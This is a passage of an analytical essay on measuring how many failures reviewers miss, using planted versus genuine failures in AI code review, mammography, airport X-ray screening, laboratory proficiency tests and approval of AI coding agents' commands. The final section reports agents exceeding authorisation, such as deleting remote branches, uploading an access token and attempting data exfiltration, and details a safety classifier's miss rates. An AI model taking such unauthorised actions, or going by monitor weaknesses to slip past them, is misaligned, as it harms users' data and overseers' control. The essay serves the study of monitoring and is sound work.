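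The same problem affects capture-recapture, a method that estimates how many failures exist from the overlap between reviewers. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), it requires the number of failures that only A, only B and both caught. If each catches 100 of the 200 failures and about 69.5 are common to both, the basic formula gives a total of 100 × 100/69.5, or about 144 failures. The miss rate would appear to be about 31% instead of 50%. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions of the method that allow some failures to be easier to detect than others.

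### Bugs found before and after merging

Software projects allow a rough check of this reasoning, because their histories show which bugs reviewers caught before a change was merged into the shared code and which were found later. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected about 500 bugs of each kind from public repositories. They had agents based on ten AI models review the original changes, without telling them that a bug existed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, included 79.6% of the bugs people had caught before merging in its top five findings for each change, and 64.2% of those found later.

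All ten models did worse on the later bugs, by between 15 and 23 points. The calculation for A and B gives a gap in the same direction, but a larger one of 39 points. The observed gap may be smaller partly because people and agents find somewhat different bugs hard.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the best agent is about 10 to 21 points if the bugs are independent. The limit of five findings doesn't explain it either, because the gap is slightly larger with ten findings (86.0% versus 68.6%).

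Wrong labels are a more serious possibility. For a bug found before merging, a reviewer's comment identifies the change that contained it. For a later bug, Yang and colleagues had to trace the repaired lines back to the change that last touched them, which may not have introduced the fault. They removed doubtful cases with an LLM, then inspected 40 of the final bugs by hand and judged 37 valid. Suppose 7.5% of all the bugs are invalid, all of them are in the later group, and the agent was never credited with finding one. Then 15% of the later group would be invalid, the agent's rate on the valid bugs there would be 64.2/0.85, or 75.5%, and the gap between the groups would shrink to 4 points. The gap would disappear if slightly under 10% of all the bugs were invalid, which a sample of 40 cannot rule out. But if the invalid bugs are spread evenly across both groups, correcting for them widens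 the gap to about 17 points.

To score the findings, a panel of three LLMs decided whether each one matched the known bug, using a reviewer's comment for the early bugs and a bug report for the later ones. A comment usually points at the faulty code, but a report may describe only the symptoms, so the panel could have failed to recognise some correct findings. The agents also read the draft that the reviewer had commented on when looking for the early bugs, but the final version when looking for the later ones.

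Other differences between the groups could result from the selection itself. The odds that an agent found a bug were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the changed lines and 1.9 times as high if it was severe, and they fell as the change got larger. If human reviewers also find visible bugs in small changes easiest, they will remove those before merging and leave harder ones behind. Selection therefore probably contributes to the gap, but Yang and colleagues estimated these effects while holding the source of the bug constant, so their analysis does not show how much.

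The benchmark's figure of 50% for the share of bugs that people caught also comes from its equal numbers of early and late bugs, so it does not measure human performance. The best agent's combined rate of 71.9% depends on the same even split. Among all bugs that eventually come to light, the agent's rate would be between 64.2% and 79.6%, depending on what share of them people catch before merging. Including bugs that never come to light could put the rate below that range.

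Breast screening shows a larger gap of the same kind. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that the top tenth of an AI system's risk scores included 93% of the cancers radiologists found at screening, but only 38% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment.

Some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images for 46 interval cancers and judged 19 (41%) to be true negatives. If the same share applied to the Norwegian data behind the first study, and the AI system gave none of those cases a high score, then it flagged 64% of the remaining cases. Invisible cancers would then explain only part of the gap. Some software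 bugs also can't be detected from what the reviewer sees. An organisation has to decide whether passing such an item counts as a miss, and apply the same rule to its planted failures.

### Valid bugs that are missing from the record

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied what a reviewer would find besides the bugs already on record. They took 20 code repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the people maintaining the code fixed over the next 18 months. Then they had agents based on ten AI models search the old code. No agent found more than 20.8% of the recorded bugs in the full set of repositories, and at most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a recorded bug.

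Anyone who treated the record as complete would therefore count more than nine findings in ten as false alarms. But when a panel of LLM judges tried to demonstrate the bugs in a sample of findings on real input, it confirmed 84% of those that matched nothing on the record. That figure may be somewhat high. One of the researchers graded 180 of the sampled findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and was unsure about 43, of which the panel had confirmed 35. The researcher judged 103 (75%) of the other 137 valid, so most findings were real bugs even on this stricter count.

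The bugs the agents found were often of different kinds from those the maintainers had fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the fixes. Failures to handle a kind of input the code should have accepted made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. Paina and colleagues suggest that maintainers tend to fix bugs that cause observable failures when people use the software, while agents notice faulty logic in the code. Neither list can supply the true mix of genuine failures, p(x), and a tester who copied the proportions of either one would copy its bias.

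Sorting failures by type also does not make reviewers' errors independent. In a study by Paina and colleagues, other models found 5% of the recorded bugs that none of nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs had found and 87% of those that all nine had found. If bugs of the same type were equally hard, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%.

We also cannot tell from the record how many bugs are missing from it. Paina and colleagues fitted three curves to the pace at which maintainers fixed the old bugs. The curves fitted the 18 months about equally well but implied totals from about 13,000 to 748,000 bugs. The best agent's 20.8% is therefore a share of the recorded bugs, and its share of all bugs is unknown.

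### Too few genuine failures

An organisation could ignore old records, run its system without planting anything and examine all the output, but it may find too few failures to measure. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested lightweight monitors that check an AI agent's steps for signs of trouble. One version caught 79% of the injected faults that disturbed the agent's behaviour, such as endless loops.

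Dubey then ran agents 30 times without injecting any faults, at a setting that makes their output more random. Eleven runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without giving an answer, in three it made up a count, and in one it combined retrieved material in a way the sources did not support. The monitors caught one of the three made-up counts. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval for that catch rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The monitors also raised alarms on 36% of healthy runs, so the one catch could have been luck.

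In a second attempt, Dubey fixed the design and analysis in advance and required at least ten fabrications. The 55 runs produced two candidates, so Dubey made no claim about how well the monitors detect fabrications. All 175 runs without injected faults produced nine candidates. At that rate, collecting ten would take about 190 runs, and 100 would take about 1,900. Dubey got more cases by provoking agents into fabricating figures, but provoked failures need to be compared with genuine ones, just like other planted failures.

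The first 30 runs were still useful. A handful of real failures is too few to establish a catch rate, but it can reveal a kind of failure that the planted test left out. Dubey had not injected silent stops, and the monitors could not detect them, but a five-line check for a missing final answer caught all seven.

### What a usable comparison set needs

Whether a failure enters the comparison set must not depend on whether the reviewer caught it. The most direct way to ensure this is to draw items at random from everything reviewed, including items the reviewer passed, and check each one closely, although this takes a lot of work when failures are rare.

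Random selection does not remove the bias if the audit misses the same hard failures as the reviewer. If the auditor in the three-class example is no better than the original reviewer, the audit finds mostly the easier failures, and the reviewer appears to have caught 69.5% of them. An auditor who finds 99% of easy failures, 95% of moderate ones and 80% of hard ones brings the estimate down to 53%, close to the true 50%. The auditor therefore needs more time or better information than the reviewer had, or a different method, such as running code instead of reading it. Mahmud's circuit designs met this condition fairly well, because simulation rather than a reader identified the faulty versions.

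The reviewer under test should see each item as it stood at the original review, with the same supporting information. Recording how each failure was found lets analysts calculate separate catch rates for failures found by the reviewer, by an audit and through later harm.

The known failures used for comparison should come from the organisation's own work. Yang and colleagues built a second set of bugs from two large private repositories. Only 22.8% of these bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public set, and the review agents caught considerably fewer of them. A company that relied on the public figures would have overestimated how many bugs its reviewers catch.

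Comparing the rates class by class also takes many failures. Even with the ten that Dubey required, a reviewer who caught seven could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

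## Planted tests in working inspection: airport screening and laboratories

Passengers rarely carry guns or bombs, so airports have very few genuine failures from which to judge their screeners. Many airports therefore plant two kinds of test item. They insert stored X-ray images of weapons into the scans of passengers' bags, which is easy enough to do hundreds of thousands of times. They also send people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, which is slower but much closer to a genuine threat. Where an airport does both, its results can be compared to see how well detection of the inserted images predicts detection of the real items. Laboratories that measure lead provide a different comparison, because some have analysed the same test samples both with and without knowing that they were being tested.

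### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection software holds a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items, and projects one at a random position into the image of an occasional bag. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), usually between 1% and 4% of bags receive a projection. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't respond to a projection in time sees a message saying it was missed. The system records every response, and the screener's score is the share of projections caught.

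The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales cite a 1964 remark by Broadbent about the efficiency of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)* (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995), dated December 1995, shows that US aviation researchers were by then preparing to evaluate the airport version.

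European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the score. Airports also use projections to improve detection, since screeners then see threats more often and get feedback on their performance. The scores therefore apply only while the system is in use.

### Projected threats and real ones at one airport

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of cabin-baggage screening at an international airport. Between July 2015 and June 2019, 728 screeners saw 1,199,838 projected threats, at a target rate of 2.9% of bags. Over the same period the airport ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry prohibited items past the checkpoint. The analysis used about 1,184 tests of 468 screeners, all with the item hidden in baggage.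 (The paper also gives these numbers as 1,194 and 474.)

For each covert test, Buser and colleagues averaged the screener's results on projections from the six months before and the six months after. They estimated how well this score predicted success in the test, controlling for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.46 times the odds of finding the real item (95% confidence interval about 1.25 to 1.72). The paper's text gives 1.48, but its table gives 1.46, which matches the underlying coefficient.

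Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. From this average, a screener one standard deviation above the mean on projections would find about 85% of the real items, and a screener one standard deviation below it about 72%. That difference is useful to an airport deciding whom to retrain. However, the projection score includes results from after each covert test, so the study shows an association rather than a forecast. A screener who failed a test and discussed it with the auditors may have been more careful afterwards.

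The screeners caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items. Their average score on projections rose during the study, from below 90% in the first five half-years to 90% or more in the last three. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% on projections should not be expected to detect 90% of actual threats, because actual threats are harder to detect on average. If a group of screeners scored 90% on projections and 79% in covert tests, the miss rate estimated from projections would be 10%, less than half the 21% in the covert tests. Collecting more projections would not close this gap, because the average would still measure only how well screeners detect projections. With more than a million projections, chance can move that average by only a small fraction of a percentage point.

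The covert tests also show how much the catch rate depends on what the testers plant. The airport graded most of the tests for difficulty. The next table gives the odds of detection at each level relative to the easiest, and the catch rates these imply. The catch rates are for a gun, a screener with an average projected score, and the analysis's baseline checkpoint and X-ray machine.

| Difficulty of covert test | Odds of detection relative to level 1 | Implied catch rate |
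|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 82% |
| Level 2 | 0.34 | 61% |
| Level 3 | 0.12 | 35% |

Moving from level 1 to level 3 lowers the odds of detection as much as replacing the screener with one who is 5.6 standard deviations worse on projections. The choice of item therefore mattered far more than the choice of screener. These screeners would catch 73% of the guns if 70% of tests were at level 1, 20% at level 2 and 10% at level 3, but only 59% if the tests were split equally among the levels. The effect of difficulty may be somewhat exaggerated, because the quality-control team reassessed each test after discussing the outcome with the screeners and may have been inclined to call an item difficult when somebody had missed it.

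The covert tests are also planted, so the 79% is not the catch rate on genuine threats either. The items and their X-ray images were real, which avoids the problems of badly inserted images. But the airport's quality-control team decided what to hide and where. A terrorist might hide a bomb better, and a careless traveller might leave a knife on top of the clothes. The records also show only whether the item was found. Screeners send many bags for a manual search because of liquids or electronics, and a test may have counted as a success when such a search turned up an item the screener had not noticed. The covert result is a better guide to the genuine rate than the projected score is, but nobody knows how far off it is.

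### Missing false alarms

Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because the system recorded only the total number of bags without projections that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke the rules on liquids or electronics. An earlier paper, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), describes another problem with cabin baggage. When a screener finds a real weapon, the system records an alarm without a projection, as it does when a screener rejects a harmless bag. In that paper's data, the rate of alarms without a projection ranged from 0% to 19% across screeners.

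Without false-alarm rates, d′ and the criterion cannot be calculated, so some of the link between projected and covert scores may come from differences in how readily screeners flag bags. This matters a lot if an airport wants to identify its most skilled screeners, but hardly at all if it wants to know how many threats get through, because screeners who flag more bags do miss fewer threats.

### Ranking reviewers and estimating their miss rate

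Like the mutant scores described earlier, projected scores can rank reviewers correctly and still give the wrong miss rate. The ranking stays correct if the plants are easier than genuine failures by about the same amount for everyone. For the same reason, projected scores can be used to compare working conditions even if every score is too high. In a four-month field study, for example, Buser used projections to find out whether screeners get worse during sessions of up to an hour. The catch rate fell with time only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute.

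Comparisons over several years are less reliable because screeners come to recognize the planted images. The airport in the four-year study used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four images of each object from different angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images each year. A screener who saw the average of 345 projections per half-year throughout the study would have seen each object at least four times on average. Buser and colleagues consider projected scores suitable for tracking performance over time, but acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the rise in scores came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images. A rising score on such a library is therefore weak evidence that screeners are missing fewer real threats.

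Earlier evidence that projections rank screeners correctly was mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) tested officers of the US Transportation Security Administration on 72 simulated X-ray images on a tablet, and found that the results were related to performance at the checkpoint. The researchers also had projection and covert-test results. According to Buser and colleagues, these two measures correlated at 0.31 in one dataset and not at all in another, and Mitroff's team concluded that the validity of projection scores was unclear. Two of the three researchers had a commercial interest in assessing screeners, which Mitroff and colleagues disclosed when presenting the work in 2017.

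However, a weak correlation does not necessarily mean that projections are a poor measure. Screeners in the later study took an average of only 2.5 covert tests each, too few to measure anyone's ability precisely. By a rough calculation, an odds ratio of 1.46 would then appear as a correlation of only about 0.25 between a screener's projected score and covert pass rate. A study with few screeners or few covert tests could easily find no correlation by chance. The larger study is better evidence, though it comes from a single airport.

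The small number of covert tests per person is also why airports need both methods. The covert tests gave a fairly precise average for the whole group, about 77% to 81% if the tests are treated as independent, but could not be used to identify weak screeners. Projections could help identify them but gave too high an average.

### How many plants it takes to score one reviewer

Psychologists call the consistency of a test its reliability, measured as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. According to Buser and colleagues, a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If the score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

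To measure reliability, they repeatedly split each screener's projections into two random halves and correlated the scores. The results closely followed the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts what happens when a test becomes k times as long:

r₂ = kr₁ / [1 + (k − 1)r₁].

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is that of the longer one. For example, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 in the first half-year, so twice as many should give 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. The following table shows how many projections each level of reliability required and the percentage of screeners who saw fewer than that in the half-year.

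| Reliability | First half-year | Eighth half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 (16%) | 189 (53%) | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 (25%) | 324 (82%) | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 (52%) | 728 (100%) | 481 |

The requirement doubled because the screeners' scores had risen. As more scores approached 100%, the differences between them shrank faster than the random error did, so the test became worse at distinguishing screeners (a ceiling effect). By the last half-year, no screener had seen enough projections for a reliability of 0.9.

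Hofer and Schwaninger had found the same problem earlier. They followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months, and most scored close to the maximum. Scores from odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 even with all seven months of data, and the correlation between successive periods was at most 0.58. In a second study of 74 people who screened hold baggage with a harder library, the correlation between odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The harder library was probably not the only reason for the higher correlations. The hold-baggage system showed prepared pictures of whole bags, so each weapon always appeared in the same bag and position, whereas the cabin system placed weapons at random.

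Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average score approaches 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest that it may make sense to drop both the easiest and the hardest images when testing individuals. Either change could improve the ranking of reviewers, because an item that everyone catches does not help separate good reviewers from poor ones. But it could also make the average score less useful as an estimate of the real catch rate. If a third of real failures are so easy that everyone catches them, a test meant to estimate the miss rate must contain the same proportion of easy items. An organisation that uses one set of plants for both purposes should at least keep the easy ones in a separate group, so that it can exclude them from the ranking and include them when estimating the miss rate.

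Reliability also differs from the precision of one person's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 plants, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate on such plants runs from about 71% to 87%, whatever the reliability. If all the reviewers were equally good, the reliability would be zero, because their scores would differ only by chance. Pooling their results would still give a precise figure for the group.

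Few organisations that review AI outputs will be able to score individual reviewers as airports do. At a planting rate of 2.9%, a reviewer has to check about 3,450 items to encounter 100 plants. The average screener in the four-year study encountered 100 in under two months. Someone who reviews 20 code changes a day would need about 170 working days to encounter 100 plants, and more than three years to encounter 481, the average number required for a reliability of 0.9. A team of ten would together encounter 100 plants in 17 working days, and 100 is enough for a rough group average.

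### Plants that look like plants

A screener may catch a projection by noticing that the picture looks wrong. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a study in which 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. They judged that 24% of the images contained a visible artefact. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay at an odd angle among neatly packed things. They judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. At least one of these faults appeared in 34% of the images.

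Artefacts let screeners recognise a projected image as a plant, and unrealistic scenarios make the set of plants too easy to detect overall. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that scores on projected threats probably overstate how often screeners detect real ones, but consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners.

Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projections. If they caught every image with an artefact and 79% of the rest, the rate in Buser's covert tests, their score would be 84%. If they also caught every image with an unrealistic scenario, it would be 86%. Such faults could therefore account for most of the nine-point gap between 88% and 79%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two studies, and screeners presumably miss some of the faulty images too.

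The raters may have noticed more artefacts than they would at work, because they had an hour of instruction on what to look for and could highlight the projected item with a red frame. But they could report only what they consciously noticed, and Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that subtler cues might affect detection without anyone being aware of them.

At least one fault appeared in 65% of the images where the system projected the weapon among loose items in a tray, such as a jacket or a laptop, but in only 8% of those where it projected the weapon into a suitcase or other bag. Among the bag images, the more crowded ones were rated as more realistic, so making the planted weapons more convincing would probably also make them harder to detect. The researchers recommend projecting more weapons into bags but still putting some in trays, because screeners might stop checking trays carefully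 if they never saw a projection there.

A better way to avoid artefacts is to prepare whole images in advance, as the hold-baggage system does. Testers can then discard any that look unrealistic and add images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. Cabin screeners would notice that such an image did not match the bag in front of them, but a person who reviews AI outputs on a screen has no physical object to compare them with. An organisation can therefore prepare complete outputs, both faulty and sound, and have somebody inspect them before they enter the queue.

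Feedback that comes too soon can mislead inspectors even when the plants are perfectly realistic. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once they learn from the message that it held no projection. A code reviewer who flagged a suspicious change and immediately learned that nobody had planted it might make the same mistake.

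### When laboratories know that they are being tested

Airport screeners know that the system tests them but should not know which bags contain a projection. Staff at many laboratories get more warning. In a declared test, also called an open test, they know which samples are the test but not the right answers. In a blind test, the samples arrive disguised as ordinary work. Sending the same material both ways keeps the difficulty constant, so a difference in results suggests that the laboratory treated the samples differently.

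Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, compared open and blind tests of up to 42 certified clinical laboratories. The laboratories received samples openly from the testing programme, and also received portions of the same samples disguised as patients' blood. A result was unacceptable if it was off by more than 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever was greater. In the open tests, 4.5% of results were unacceptable, compared with 17.7% in the blind tests. Using the open tests to estimate the rate of unacceptable results in ordinary work would have underestimated that rate by a factor of about four.

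A smaller pilot study by the US Environmental Protection Agency found a difference in the same direction. EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes how 12 clients of accredited laboratories slipped test samples of dust and paint into their usual shipments. Every laboratory had produced acceptable results on samples from the same batches in a declared round. In the blind rounds, 29 results, or about 11%, fell outside the limits used in the declared round. The declared round produced only about 36 results, one for each of three sample types per laboratory. If its true failure rate had also been 11%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 1.5%, assuming that the results were independent. They probably were not, since no more than four laboratories accounted for the blind failures on any one type of sample. The pilot therefore adds some support to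 the blood study but is much weaker evidence on its own.

Some of the difference may have arisen outside the measurement. More people handle blind samples, and a clerical mistake can spoil a good result. EPA found that some of its most extreme values came from laboratories reporting invalid amounts. It kept those values in one version of its analysis because a client would have used them to decide what to do about contamination.

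Extra care in declared tests is another likely cause. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that a laboratory may measure a test sample several times and report the average, when it would measure an ordinary sample only once. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop other work and recalibrate their instruments for a test. Averaging just two measurements could produce a gap as large as the one in the blood study. If measurement errors are normally distributed and centred on the true value, a laboratory that gets 17.7% of single measurements wrong would get only 5.6% wrong by averaging two. This does not show that the laboratories did so. Reviewers could likewise score better on declared test items by reading them twice. A reviewer who misses 20% of failures in one reading would miss only 4% after two independent readings.

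Laboratories can also rank differently when they know they are being tested. In the first phase of the blood study, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently in declared and blind tests. Seven met the 80% standard in the declared tests but failed it in the blind ones. Declared tests alone would thus have grouped careful laboratories with those that were careful only for the test. Parsons and colleagues nevertheless consider most of the differences clinically insignificant, though two of the seven laboratories had discrepancies large enough to prompt further investigation. They suggest that occasional blind tests might discourage laboratories from giving declared samples special treatment.

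Declared tests may also be too easy. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, examine the tests given to firearms examiners, who decide whether a particular gun fired a bullet. Error rates on one major provider's tests are usually 1% or less. The provider's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. The company states that its tests do not establish error rates for the field, but people in court often treat them as if they do.

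In 2023 the same provider issued a test in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the gun under comparison. Three came from another gun, and examiners wrongly matched them to the gun under comparison in 161 of 840 answers, or 19%. The fourth came from a different type of firearm and was easy to rule out, and only one of 279 answers wrongly matched it. Including that bullet lowers the error rate to 14%. This test was also declared, so a lack of warning cannot explain the unusually high error rate. A committee of the examiners' professional association ruled out swapped samples and attributed the errors to the examiners' decisions, while Scurich and Albright put more weight on the design of the tests and on weaknesses in the discipline.

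How uncertain answers are scored matters just as much. For the three harder bullets, 407 of the 840 answers were "inconclusive". Leaving these out raises the error rate from 19% to 37%. Reviewers of AI outputs often have a similar option, such as asking a colleague or sending an item back with a question. Test designers have to decide in advance whether such a response to a planted failure counts as a catch, based on whether somebody would then have found the failure in ordinary work.

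Blind tests are more work to run than declared tests. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that declared tests differ from routine cases in their packaging, paperwork and distribution, and a blind test has to match routine cases in all three. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center introduced blind tests in six departments, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Before creating any cases, the center studied how evidence reached each department, so that the planted cases would arrive in the usual way. The programme runs alongside the declared tests that accreditation requires, and tests the laboratory's whole quality management system.

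## Human and automated approval of AI coding agents' actions

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Because a command can delete files or publish private data, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was designed to ask the user before running one. The user inspects each proposed action and approves or rejects it. Many users tire of the requests and stop reading them, so Anthropic added an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier is an LLM that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. Actions that only read files go ahead without a check, as do edits to files inside the project.

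In this setting, a failure is an action that is dangerous or that the user did not authorise. Blocking it is a catch and allowing it is a miss.

### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 testers whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. The testers worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

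| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for the classifier, so chance cannot explain the gap. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' misses were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they blocked six. Some planted requests were therefore probably harder for both to catch, because either the commands or the sessions around them differed. Anthropic does not say whether every tester saw the same command. Because the misses overlapped, having the testers review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0%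 to 89.6%.

Each tester saw only one command, so the experiment cannot show how much people differ. Every tester might have had a one-in-seven chance of blocking the command, or one tester in seven might block every such command while the rest approve everything. The experiment also cannot show how the catch rate changes with difficulty, because all the commands were "clearly dangerous". Real failures are often less obvious. Anthropic's log of incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work in a shared code store), and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. People probably catch at most 13.6% of actions like these in daily work.

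The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In the blood-lead study, laboratories did better when they knew which samples were tests, and a similar effect here would also make 13.6% too high. But the testers may have paid less attention to the requests because they assumed that the evaluation concerned their coding, or that nothing in a study environment could do real harm.

The testers were also not working on their own code. A developer who could lose a week's work has a stronger reason to read a request and knows better which files matter, which would make 13.6% too low. Nobody has measured the size of these opposing effects, so we don't know whether people at work catch more or fewer clearly dangerous commands than the testers did.

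Testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Anthropic writes that developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. If fatigue caused the decline, 5% may be a better estimate than 13.6% for a long working day. However, testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. Randomizing the command's position for each tester beforehand would reduce this problem, but the article does not describe how the experimenters chose it.

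It also gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment, which makes the human result hard to interpret. If the testers rejected 3% of harmless requests, their d′ was about 0.8, meaning that they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Better information about each command might then help. If they rejected only 0.1%, their d′ was about 2.0, meaning that they could often see a difference but blocked only the most alarming requests. In that case, fewer requests or a lower criterion might help.

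Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment to support making auto mode the default. It also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The article does not list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot judge how representative they were. It calls the participants "professional testers", while its chart caption, as reproduced in Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for modest flaws to reverse. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier blocks a much larger share of clearly dangerous commands than people who approve requests out of habit. It did not test people who read every request carefully. Anthropic wrote earlier in the year that handing decisions to the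 classifier is "arguably a regression" for them, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

People did much better in a browser game in which players approved or rejected an agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed about a third of the threats. The miss rate for obviously destructive commands was 11.7%, compared with 86.4% for the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew to look for them. They also raised many false alarms, such as blocking a routine command that clears old build files 45% of the time. The experiments on rarity would predict this pattern, although the players were volunteers and may have known more about security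 than the testers.

Within the game, the miss rate also depended on the command. Players approved the most frequently missed one, `npm run analyze`, 64.7% of the time. It looks routine, but it runs whatever script the project defines under that name, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The script appeared in the agent's history just above the request, but most players evidently did not read it or did not see the danger.

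### Why a 97% approval rate is not a miss rate

In ordinary use, Anthropic reports, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. It is tempting to conclude that they miss 97% of dangerous actions, but the figure covers all requests, and most of those are probably harmless. With a base rate b, the approval rate is

b(1 − H) + (1 − b)(1 − F).

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A user who rejects 300 requests approves 97%, but the miss rate is zero if those 300 include all ten dangerous requests and 100% if they include none. A perfect reviewer would reject only the ten dangerous requests and approve 99.9%, more than real users do.

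The approval rate sets a minimum for the miss rate only when dangerous requests are more common than rejections. If 10% of requests were dangerous, people who rejected 3% of all requests would miss at least 70% of the dangerous ones. Nothing suggests that dangerous requests are nearly that common.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. It treats the difference as a sign that people approve commands without much thought. That may well be true, but people can also reject a plan because they would rather do the work another way. Some rejections of commands presumably have the same cause, so the 3% includes some actions that users did not think were dangerous.

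Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These actions arose in real work, but neither percentage is a miss rate, because each is a share of flagged sessions, not of the dangerous actions that the agent attempted. The two modes are also hard to compare because users choose which one to work in and may choose differently for risky tasks. If the monitoring flags sessions because the classifier blocked something in them, those sessions also enlarge the auto mode denominator and lower its percentage.

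### Genuine overeager actions and synthetic data leaks

In March 2026, before the tester experiment, Anthropic had published results for the classifier on both genuine and synthetic failures. The genuine failures were 52 "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. An Anthropic employee had rejected each action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The synthetic failures were 1,000 generated attempts to send private data to an outside destination (data exfiltration). Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work.

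| Test set | Error measured | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 genuine overeager actions | Misses | 17% | about 8% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Misses | 5.7% | about 4% to 7% |
| 10,000 actions from ordinary work | False alarms | 0.4% | about 0.3% to 0.5% |

The first interval assumes nine misses out of 52, but Anthropic may have averaged several runs, because its reported 6.6% miss rate for the classifier's first stage does not correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52. That stage is a quick filter instructed to err towards blocking, and it wrongly blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions. A second stage reasons about the blocked actions and allows most of them, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises the miss rate on genuine failures to 17%.

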